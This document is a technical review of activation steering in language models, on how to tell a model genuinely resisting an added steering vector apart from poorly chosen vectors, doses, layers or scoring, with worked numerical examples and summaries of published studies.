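# Telling genuine steering resistance apart from poorly chosen steering vectors

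## What counts as steering resistance, and what can look like it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to its internal activations, which shifts the output towards whatever the vector represents, such as a topic or a habit like flattery. Steering resistance, in the strict sense, is a reduction or reversal of this effect caused by the model's own processing, when the vector has already been shown to work and is added at the right strength. A steering attempt can look resisted if the output barely shifts, or if it shifts and then returns to the task while the experimenter is still adding the vector. These results usually have more ordinary possible explanations, and much of the work in a resistance study goes into ruling them out.

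### The steering operation

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it, which is why adding a steering vector from outside can work.

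Steering makes one such addition. Let h be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v the steering vector, and α a number that sets the strength. Then

h' = h + αv

and the remaining layers carry on from h' as if nothing had happened. A negative α pushes the other way. The model's weights stay as they were.

Most studies get v in one of two ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and made two copies of each, one ending in the answer letter that matches a behaviour and one ending in the opposite letter. They recorded the residual stream at the letter and averaged the difference over all N pairs:

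v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The result is a contrastive vector. Whatever the two copies share cancels out, ideally leaving only the behaviour. When the researchers added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B with a multiplier of 2, the model endorsed a user's proposal to eat nothing but dessert. When they subtracted it, the model politely objected, mentioning sugar and fat.

The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the encoder, z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, where σ sets weak entries to zero. The decoder, x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec, turns z back into an approximation of x. Each entry of z is an SAE latent, often with a label such as "culinary terms", and the matching row of W_dec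 is a direction in the residual stream. To steer with a latent, an experimenter adds a multiple of its row to the residual stream. This method needs no contrasting examples, but it relies on the label.

The remaining choices are the layer, the token positions and the strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. They added the vector at every position after the prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also used layer 13 for that model but added the vector only at the last token position. This difference hardly matters for a single multiple-choice answer, but it matters a great deal for a claim about recovery. If the vector is added at every generated token, text that returns to the task does so despite continued steering, whereas the effect of a vector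 added only at the prompt may simply have faded as the text grew. The coefficient α means little by itself, because the strength of steering depends on the length of αv relative to that of h (the residual-norm fraction), and the length of h differs between layers and models.

### Four claims behind "the model resisted"

The sentence "the larger model resisted steering" can assert four different things, and the evidence for one of them will not do for another.

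The most modest claim is that the effect was small. Supporting it requires only a score for the target behaviour with and without the vector, at a stated strength, with error bars. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and found that steering became less effective as the models grew. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, summarise this as larger models appearing to "drown out" steering. That phrase suggests a mechanism, which a comparison of effect sizes cannot establish. The comparison may also be unfair, because raw steering coefficients can by themselves produce an apparent rise or decline with model size, as Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *When Is a Steerable Concept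 Representation Real?*

Passive attenuation means that the perturbation shrinks or loses influence as it passes through the later layers, because of ordinary computation that would treat any vector in much the same way. Some of this is close to unavoidable. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) notes that residual streams grow longer with depth, so a vector half as long as the stream where it enters is only a sixth as long once the stream has tripled, even if no layer changes the vector. Transformers also rescale the stream before a layer reads it (layer normalisation), and a long added vector makes the rescaling divide by a larger number, which shrinks the vector along with everything else. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the reverse effect by removing the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from the last attention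 layer of the small model Pythia-160M. Only the rescaling could react downstream, and it offset part of the removal's effect.

An experimenter can test for passive attenuation by running the model on identical text with and without steering, then tracking the difference between the two residual streams across later layers. If the attenuation is passive, unrelated vectors of equal length should shrink at about the same rate.

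A steered response recovers when its text moves off the task and then returns to it while steering continues. A single score for the whole response can't show this, so an evaluator has to score the response in sequential pieces and confirm that the vector was present throughout. Even then, the evidence shows only that the text recovered, not what brought it back. The best-known reported case is explicit ESR (endogenous steering resistance), in which a steered response openly restarts and scores better on its last attempt than on its first. McKenzie and colleagues found it in 3.8% of steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B.

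The strongest claim is that the model counteracted the perturbation, meaning that some part of the network responded to this vector in particular and reduced its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report a partial precedent in *The Hydra Effect*. When they knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer increased its own effect and compensated. However, they were removing a component, and a network that compensates for a missing component does not necessarily counteract an added vector.

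Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the residual stream by reading what is there and writing its negative. Such a component would weaken a steering vector, but it would do the same to any other content in the space it clears, so the loss still counts as passive attenuation. They add that this deletion may be conditional, operating only in some cases, which would make it a borderline case. To show counteraction, an experimenter therefore has to find components whose output opposes the vector, show that they respond to it more than to unrelated vectors of equal length, and show that disabling them makes the steering effect grow.

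A steering signal can fade across later layers without the network counteracting it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the added direction remained at each later layer. The amount decayed, and they concluded that the network "actively attenuates" perturbations. The decay is equally consistent with passive attenuation. It would also appear if later layers had converted the signal into other directions and continued to use it.

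Counteraction is the clear case of steering resistance. Recovery can also count, once rival explanations are ruled out. But a model may restart because it has just processed its own off-topic sentence, much as it would process anyone else's, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as resistance.

### One weak result, many possible causes

Results from Panickssery and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell resistance from a poorly chosen vector. On 50 test questions, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility is willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector at the same layer and with the same multiplier lowered the corresponding probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it gave 0.56. The model could be resisting the sycophancy vector, but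 the choice of layer or vector could also explain the result. These figures come from layer 13, while the best layer in the 13B model was usually 14 or 15, and the sycophancy vector may be a poor one for this kind of question.

Suppose that an unsteered model shows the target behaviour in 10% of 1,000 responses and the steered model shows it in 14% of another 1,000. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 100 responses in each condition, the gap would be less than one standard error and would need no further explanation. Each of the following would produce the 14% rate.

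- The direction is wrong. The vector mostly encodes something else, perhaps a formal tone or the answer letter B, and overlaps only a little with the behaviour. If its cosine with the useful direction is 0.2, only a fifth of its length pushes where it should.
- The dose is wrong. The vector is fine but αv is too short, and at three times the strength the score would have been 45%. Or αv is too long, and the score has already passed its peak and come back down.
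- The inputs respond in opposite ways. On half of the prompts the behaviour rises from 10% to 28%, and on the other half it falls from 10% to zero. The average is 14%.
- The text is broken. Of the 1,000 steered responses, 400 are gibberish, and the scorer marks gibberish as lacking the behaviour. All 140 hits come from the 600 readable responses, where the rate is 23%.
- The model resisted. The behaviour appears at the start of 400 responses, 260 of them drop it before the end, and the scorer grades the ending. Alternatively nothing shows in the text at all, because later layers have cancelled most of the vector before it could affect a word. Passive attenuation would leave the same score.

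The more ordinary explanations for apparent resistance are all plausible. A wrong direction can look strong on one test and have almost no effect on another. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), contrastive vectors beat random vectors by 4.94 standardised units when the answers kept their original encoding, but by roughly zero when the encoding was reversed. People usually choose SAE latents by looking at the input text that activates them, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents which capture input patterns rarely have a clear effect on the output. Steering improved two- to threefold once they discarded latents with weak output effects. Some behaviours may also have no right direction to find. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces much of the unreliability of contrastive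 vectors to behaviours that a single direction in activation space approximates badly.

Steering vectors also often move the model away from the intended behaviour. Tan and colleagues call inputs where this happens anti-steerable, and in several of their 40 datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the quality of free text, and they restricted the range of multipliers they used.

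A single average leaves out nearly all the information needed to tell these cases apart, including how the effect varies between prompts, whether the text was readable, and when in the response the behaviour appeared. Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, a mediocre vector applied at too high a strength, to prompts that respond in opposite ways, could produce an average of 14%.

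Running control vectors through the same procedure helps explain a weak steering result. A negative control vector has the same length as the steering vector but random or unrelated content, so it should not produce the target effect. If it also raises the score from 10% to 14%, the gain comes from disturbing the model in general, not from the concept. A positive control vector has already produced a known effect in the same model at the same layer and strength. If it fails this time, the set-up is probably at fault, and the steering vector's weak result is not yet evidence of resistance.

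### Which explanation to test first

Checking the vector comes first, mainly because it takes little effort. For a contrastive vector, Braun compares each pair's activation difference with the average over all pairs; the better they agree, the more reliably the vector steers. This check uses activations the experimenter already has from building the vector and requires no steered text. For SAE latents, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) predicts from the decoder weights alone which latents will need a large coefficient to reach a given behavioural threshold. Neither check proves that a vector represents the concept it is labelled with, but a bad result can still save weeks of work.

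By comparison, a proper test for recovery takes a lot of work. McKenzie and colleagues generated almost 24,000 steered responses across five models, calibrated the steering strength separately for each latent, and had another language model split every response into attempts and grade them. Experiments on what caused the restarts require further work. If the vector never represented the intended concept, such a study only measures how a model behaves under an unidentified disturbance.

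The next things to check are dose and layer, since a claim of resistance assumes that both are suitable. They can't be checked entirely separately from the direction, because testing a direction means steering with it at some strength, so in practice it takes a couple of passes to settle both. Checking for anti-steerable inputs and broken text then takes little extra work, because it only requires rereading the responses from the dose runs, prompt by prompt. It is worth scoring responses for recovery, testing what produces it, and following the perturbation through later layers only after these checks are done.

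Before anyone blames a model for a failed steering test, some vector should have passed the same test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used a strict test to check whether a contrastive vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B had an effect specific to that concept, and the vector failed. They argue that nobody can interpret such a failure without a pass to compare it with, so they also tested a vector that switches English text into French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

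It also helps to fix the settings before looking for resistance. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chooses the layer on one set of examples, then the strength, and freezes both before the final test, even if steering then fails. Without such a rule, a researcher can adjust the strength until restarts appear, which makes the measured restart rate mean little.

The last step is to show that the vector works outside the disputed case, ideally on prompts where nothing in the task opposes it. If it reliably changes the behaviour there, but does little at the same layer and strength on prompts where the task does oppose it, the model's own processing becomes a serious possible cause. However, the two sets of prompts will also differ in other ways, any of which might make an input anti-steerable.

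## Testing whether a vector represents the intended concept

Experimenters name a contrastive vector after the concept they chose the examples to show, but the calculation averages all the differences between the examples, including unintended ones. They have to check that the vector represents the intended concept before they can count a weak steering effect as evidence of resistance.

### Agreement and separation among the examples

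The cheapest evidence is already in the data used to build the vector. Let Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be the activation difference for pair i, so that the steering vector v is the mean of all the Δᵢ. Directional agreement is the cosine between each pair's difference and v, averaged over the pairs:

cos(Δᵢ, v) = (Δᵢ · v) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when a pair's difference points in the same direction as the vector, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

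Three pairs in two dimensions might have differences (4, 3), (4, −3) and (5, 0), each of length 5. Their mean is (4.33, 0), and their cosines with it are 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.87. If the third difference is reversed to (−5, 0), the mean shrinks to (1, 0), the cosines become 0.8, 0.8 and −1, and their average falls to 0.2. The differences are as long as before, but they mostly cancel, and the vector now pushes the third example away from the behaviour.

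The separability index d′ measures how far apart the activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread. To compute it, project every activation onto the line through the two group means, which gives one number per example. Then

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where m and σ² are the mean and variance of the projected values in each group. Suppose the examples with the behaviour land at 4, 5 and 6, and those without it at 1, 2 and 3. The means are 3 apart and both sample variances are 1, so d′ = 3. If the groups land at 1, 5 and 9 and at −2, 2 and 6 instead, the means are still 3 apart but the variances are 16, and d′ drops to 0.75. The steering vector has the same length in both cases. If the groups were bell-shaped, a cut-off halfway between the means would sort about 93% of examples correctly in the first case and about 65% in the second.

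Both measures make a vector look better than it is when it is tested on the same pairs used to build it, because every pair pulls the mean towards itself. If N differences have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, their average cosine with their own mean is still 1/√N. This is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten, so with a small set it is safer to build the vector on some pairs and measure agreement on the rest.

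*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these numbers predict how well steering works. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 others to test it. It measured how much steering changed the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the matching answer minus its raw score for the other answer. On the datasets where steering worked best, the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and the two groups of activations were fully separate. On the worst datasets, the differences scattered, some at right angles to the vector, and the groups overlapped. Higher directional agreement and higher d′ both predicted a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

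The same team built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 with one another, so some were almost at right angles, yet on average the prompt types steered about equally well. Some of the difference between vectors comes from where the researchers recorded the activations, because a model that is about to produce an answer letter is doing something different from a model that has just read one. In a resistance study, a low cosine with another group's published vector therefore isn't a sign that a new vector is wrong. Two groups can also report similar scores for "the sycophancy vector" while adding quite different vectors to the model.

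Braun's master's thesis extends this work on the same model and datasets, in part by measuring cancellation, which is the typical length of the individual differences divided by the length of their mean. This ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. When the differences all have similar lengths, the ratio is roughly one over the average cosine, so even the vectors for the most steerable datasets had an average cosine of only about 0.5. Values near 1 are therefore unlikely in real data of this kind, and falling short of them is not a reason to discard a vector.

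High directional agreement does not guarantee better steering. In the thesis, prompts with an instruction or worked examples produced much higher agreement than the standard prompts. With some of these prompt types, a vector built from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets. These vectors steered no better than the others, so a researcher who chose the training prompt by agreement alone would have picked one of these types without improving steering. This is probably because every pair contains the same two opposing instructions, which add the same difference each time, whether or not it has much to do with the behaviour in the test questions.

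Braun attributes unreliable steering mainly to how the model represents a behaviour, and concludes that better training prompts won't fix it. That may be right for these datasets, but all seven prompt types shared the same underlying questions and test format. The experiments also cover only one model, from 2023, and score its choice between two answers instead of text it writes.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, remove the first of these limits. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The correlation between directional agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. A related measure did slightly better overall, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.82. It divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total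 variance within the two groups. This total includes every dimension, whereas d′ uses only the variance along the steering direction. Across all six models, the related measure's correlation with steerability was 0.76, which leaves about two-fifths of the variation in steerability unexplained.

They also ran a simulation in which they planted a feature with a known direction. Both measures rose and fell with the cosine between the recovered vector and the true direction (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91). This is the best available reason to think the measures reflect the vector's direction and don't predict well only by chance. However, the simulated noise was random, so the simulation didn't test the systematic errors that are the concern in real datasets. The tests on real models also still used multiple-choice answers.

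### Whether the output step can read the concept

Agreement and separability describe the activations at one layer, but don't show whether the rest of the model turns the difference into words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a check for this called the Linear Accessibility Profile. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. The unembedding is the model's final step, and normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

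The profile has three numbers per layer. Logit-lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the top score at that layer. The probe gap is the increase in accuracy when a small trained network transforms the activation before the unembedding. Perturbation sensitivity is the average change in the output scores, per unit of vector length, when a random vector 1% as long as the residual stream is added at that layer.

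Billa distinguishes three regimes by comparing accuracy with and without the trained network. When even the trained network can't recover the answer, Billa concludes that the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer and that no steering method can work. When the network recovers the answer but the logit lens doesn't, the concept is present in a form that the output step can't use directly, so a contrastive vector should fail, although a more flexible method might succeed. When the logit lens recovers the answer, a contrastive vector should work. The experiments support the predictions about contrastive vectors in the last two regimes, but they fall well short of showing that no method can work in the first. One small network's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing, and Billa did not try the more flexible methods.

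To test the profile, Billa wrote families of prompts with exactly two possible one-token answers, such as Europe or Asia, and steered towards one of them. Across 24 families and five models, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation arises because families with an accuracy near zero also have a steering effect near zero. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models.

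The individual results for Gemma-2-2B are more useful than the correlation because they show that the profile predicts failure better than success. Billa suggests that steering is likely to be viable above an accuracy of 0.1 and negligible below 0.05. Steering moved the target's probability by less than one percentage point in every family below 0.05 with a reported effect, which supports the lower threshold. But it also moved the probability by less than five points in five of the twelve families above 0.1.

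Odd and even numbers are an exception. Logit-lens accuracy for this family reached about 0.27, yet steering towards "odd" did almost nothing. When Billa put the steering vector through the unembedding, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The model represented the concept in a readable form, but the vector missed it. When the target is a particular word, this check takes seconds, and it tests the vector directly, whereas logit-lens accuracy only tests whether the concept is readable in the model.

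The logit-lens profile suits one-token facts much better than habits like flattery, which have no single correct next token. Logit-lens accuracy for Billa's factual concepts stayed at zero through the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects on Llama 2 7B at around layer 13 of 32, well inside that range. Zero logit-lens accuracy is therefore a good reason to doubt a vector meant to produce the word "Paris", but a weak reason to doubt one for sycophancy.

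### Does a negative projection mean that the model lacks the knowledge?

Billa also used a clustering algorithm to group the prompts on which steering failed, meaning those where the model's top prediction was not the target. The algorithm grouped them by five measurements taken at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy. The shares below are ranges over three families of prompts.

| Failure type | Share of failures | What marks it | Billa's reading or advice |
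|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation projects negatively onto the steering vector | A "model knowledge problem", not a failure of the tool |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements match those of correct prompts | The correct token ranks second to fifth, so look at the full list of predictions |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High perturbation sensitivity, activation far from the group's centre | Unstable representation, so try a neighbouring layer |
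| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity and a low projection | The model does not process the prompt |

Billa's steering vector is the mean activation for prompts whose answer is the target minus the mean for all other prompts. Billa adds the vector to those other prompts, which should therefore project negatively onto it. For the largest group, however, Billa blames the model, taking a negative projection to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt.

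Suppose the activations for the target prompts average (8, 6) and those for the other prompts average (6, 8). The steering vector is their difference, (2, −2). Its dot product is +4 with the target average and −4 with the other average. Similarly, a prompt such as "The capital of England is" should have a negative dot product with a vector that points from London to Paris, because the model predicts "London".

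The failures may also have occurred because some prompts started too far on the London side for one addition of the vector to move them across. Adding the vector once raises any prompt's dot product by 8, which takes the average prompt from −4 to +4. A prompt at (4, 9) starts at −10 and ends at −2, still on the London side. That prompt needs a larger multiple of the vector, and its failure doesn't come from missing knowledge or resistance in the model.

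Billa's reading could still be right for some prompts. Missing knowledge is a natural explanation when the target is the correct answer, the unsteered model gets it wrong, and the activation projects negatively. Checking the unsteered answers would settle most cases, since a model that correctly answers "London" before steering almost certainly has the concept. A negative projection is equally poor evidence of resistance, again because it measures the activation before steering.

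### When the vector carries the answer's format

A direction is entangled when it moves several things at once because the training examples changed them together. Directional agreement can't detect this, and can even be higher for an entangled vector than for a clean one. Suppose each pair's difference has a behaviour part of size 1 and an answer-letter part of size 3. If the matching answer is always B, every difference is (1, 3). Agreement is a perfect 1, but the vector's cosine with the behaviour is only 0.32. If the matching answer is B in half of the pairs and A in the other half, the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their mean is (1, 0). This vector points exactly at the behaviour, but its agreement is only 0.32.

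*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for this kind of entanglement by keeping a vector fixed while changing how the answers are written. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The researchers built vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new items with the letters reassigned.

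A vector meant to push answers from taboo towards expected can be tested on a prompt where the letters have been reassigned so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector encodes the meaning, A should gain on B (the meaning margin). If it encodes the format, C should gain on A (the format margin), as it did in training, even though C now means normal. For this reassignment, the format margin rose by 3.00 and the meaning margin fell by 0.33, measured in log-likelihood after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. With the original letters, where both margins compare the same two letters, the shared margin rose by 4.63. Across all five reassignments, the format margin rose by 3.00 to 4.13, while the change in the meaning margin ranged from −0.97 to +2.18.

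A larger version of the test varied the options' meanings, their order on the page and their names (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3), for 108 combinations. The effect followed the option's place in its series, so a vector trained towards C also steered the model towards Z and 3, though less strongly. This format effect was larger than the effect of meaning in three of the four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the meaning effect was larger, at 2.20 against 1.55.

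To find which part of the vector was responsible, the researchers then identified the directions in activation space to which the scores of the option letters are most sensitive, and split the vector into a part inside those directions and a part outside them. The inside part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the format effect, while the outside part had the other 84.6% and kept 1.0%. This may help explain how Braun and colleagues could find vectors that were nearly at right angles yet steered about equally well, since cosine similarity gives the part of each vector with little effect the same weight as the active part.

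Removing the format part left a vector with only a tiny effect on the meaning margin, so what remained was not a clean behaviour vector. Building the vector from an earlier position, before the model has read the question and the options, also removed nearly all of the format effect but left almost no meaning effect.

Averaging over formats worked better. The researchers built a vector under each of the six letter assignments, took the mean and rescaled it to the original length. This reduced the advantage of format over meaning in all four models and reversed it in Llama and Gemma. Mistral kept a small format advantage. The researchers tested the averaged vector on the same six assignments used to build it, so its behaviour under an unfamiliar format is less certain. Still, the result counts against the view that training data makes little difference, at least when the original data ties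 the behaviour to a fixed letter.

Vectors are often entangled with the answer format, but not always, so each new vector needs its own check. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, vectors again followed the format in three models and the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect favoured meaning under all five reassignments. That test used different layers and strengths, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

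Free text gives an independent test, and the audit's results on it are directly relevant to apparent resistance. The researchers applied the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues to Llama 2 7B and 13B and had three language models grade 918 written responses on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the refusal vector greatly increased refusal on multiple-choice questions but did not detectably increase it in written responses (a change of −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the multiple-choice margin fell by 0.48, while sycophancy in the written answers rose by 1.11.

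The sycophancy vector made the models' written answers more sycophantic, though someone who saw only the multiple-choice results could have concluded that the models resisted it. The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the written test used twice the steering strength, and the interval around the written effect just includes zero for one model, the 13B. The comparison is still strong enough to show that a flat multiple-choice score doesn't by itself establish resistance.

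Entanglement with answer letters is easy to test because an experimenter can reassign the letters. A vector can also be entangled with the computation the model needs for the task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines a signal in a model's activations that marks a type of failure on medical questions. About 88% of the contrastive signal was shared with the task computation, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Steering with such a vector may fail to correct the error because it also damages correct reasoning, and an experimenter could mistake that damage for resistance to steering.

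### What a failed or successful check allows one to infer

If a vector does badly on these checks, a failed steering attempt provides almost no evidence about resistance, because a bad vector would fail whether or not the model resists. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts with a 10% credence that the model resists. If steering with a bad vector fails 95% of the time either way, a failure should leave that credence at 10%. Now suppose that steering with a good vector fails 80% of the time if the model resists and 20% of the time if it doesn't, because the dose or layer may still be wrong. A failure would then raise the credence to about 31%, which is a meaningful increase but far from enough to establish resistance.

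Good results on these checks show that the activations contain a consistent difference, but not that the model uses it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of examples. Billa trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on Gemma-2-2B, and they identified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

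Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe detects with what the model uses. They took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split its direction into SAE latents. Of the 100 latents most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared latents flipped 12% and the probe-only latents 8.5%, so the probe-only latents did have some effect on the answers.

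The gap between how well a vector detects a concept and how well it steers can be partly closed. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions in which a change has the largest effect on later computation. The restricted probes were slightly worse at detecting concepts (median accuracy of 90.4%, against 93.8% for unrestricted probes) but substantially better at steering. If a vector detects a concept well but steers badly, researchers may therefore need to rebuild it before attributing the failure to the model's behaviour.

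Steering is a stricter test than reading, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, but even successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction. In the NormBank audit, the researchers also built a vector from the direction that most raised one option letter's score over another's on the training prompts. It had about twice the format effect of the contrastive vector, which they built by comparing activations for different labels. Since they designed the first vector to change the letters' scores, its success is no evidence that the model uses that direction when it judges social norms.

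A vector is worth using in a resistance study if its pairs agree on examples not used to build it, if its effect persists when the answer format changes, and if it changes written text in the intended way on at least some prompts. The last condition matters most because it alone tests the kind of output in which recovery could appear. Researchers should revise a vector that fails this condition, even if the model appears to resist steering.

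## Setting steering strength and layer so that models can be compared

Even a vector that represents the right concept can fail at the wrong strength or layer. Within one model, trying other settings will usually reveal the mistake. The mistake is easier to miss when comparing models, because using the same coefficient at the same relative depth looks fair even when it amounts to a very different intervention in each model. This matters most for the claim that larger models resist steering more.

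### Why a coefficient is not a dose

Because the coefficient α leaves out the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream, Wu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the stream instead. If d is the steering vector and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, then

h' = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖

Dividing d by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, so the added vector always has length c‖h‖. The number c is the residual-norm fraction. An experimenter who adds αd instead can work out the fraction afterwards:

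c = α‖d‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose two models both receive a coefficient of 2. In the first, the vector is 4 units long and the stream 20, so the fraction is 8/20, or 0.4. In the second, the vector is 10 units long and the stream 160, so the fraction is 20/160, or 0.125. The second model receives a longer vector, but the fraction is less than a third of the first model's, and matching it would take a coefficient of 6.4. Someone who looked only at the coefficients could mistake the weaker steering for resistance.

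Differences of this size occur in practice. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered verb tense and aspect, using coefficients of 5 to 25 for an 8B Llama model and 100 to 250 for a 7B Qwen model. The paper attributes the gap to the generally larger norms of the Qwen model's activations. Within each model, the best coefficient also tended to rise with depth, as the activations grew.

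Two vectors in the same model can also differ in length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that at a coefficient of 3, a vector for autonomy was usable, while a vector for deference made the output collapse. It concludes that coherence depends on a vector's direction and not just its magnitude. That may be true, but these vectors are weak evidence for it, because the autonomy vector was 10.6 units long and the deference vector 28.5. The same coefficient therefore added about 32 units in one case and 86 in the other.

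Raj deals with both problems. At each layer, Raj rescales all seven behaviour vectors to their mean length m, so that a given α adds the same length whatever the behaviour. Raj then reports

η = |α| m / r

where r is the mean length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. This is the residual-norm fraction without its sign, and it allows comparisons between layers and models.

The result depends on which tokens go into the average length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures how much the length varies in seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation was 12.5% of the mean across generated tokens but 140% across all prompt tokens. Most of this difference comes from the first token, whose residual stream can be extremely long in Llama and Qwen models. If 99 tokens of a prompt have length 20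 and the first has length 1,000, the average is about 30. A vector of length 6 then appears to have a fraction of 0.2, but the fraction is 0.3 for nearly every token. Averaging over only the tokens that will receive the vector is safer, and in a recovery study those are the generated tokens.

Equal fractions do not guarantee equal effects, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) estimated the coefficient at which steering reached half of its full effect for six combinations of model and steering goal. The largest coefficient was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each by the length of the residual stream reduced this ratio to about 22, nearly all of it due to one model, Gemma-3-12B. The other five values differed by a factor of only 2.7. The fraction is therefore a much better starting point than the coefficient, but an unusual model can still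 need a very different fraction. Equal fractions can also both be many times larger than any natural change in the two models' activations.

### Turning the activation and lengthening it

Adding a vector does two things to an activation. It turns the activation towards the steering direction, and it usually makes it longer. Aparin and Gaintseva separate these effects. Let κ be the cosine between the activation and the steering direction before steering. Adding a vector with residual-norm fraction c changes the cosine to

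κ' = (κ + c) / √(1 + 2κc + c²)

and multiplies the activation's length by the square root in the denominator. For an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction (κ = 0), this gives:

| Residual-norm fraction | Turn towards the vector | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 12% |
| 1 | 45° | 41% |
| 2 | 63° | 124% |

Small doses mostly turn the activation. As the dose grows, each further increase turns it less and lengthens it more.

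The starting angle matters as well. To reach a chosen cosine γ, the required fraction is

c = γ√(1 − κ²) / √(1 − γ²) − κ

Suppose two models are steered with vectors whose norms are the same fraction of their activation norms. If one model's activations naturally point away from the steering direction, they will end up less aligned with it, and the weaker effect could be mistaken for resistance. For example, reaching a cosine of 0.5 with the steering direction takes a fraction of 0.58 when the starting cosine is 0, but 0.85 when it is −0.3.

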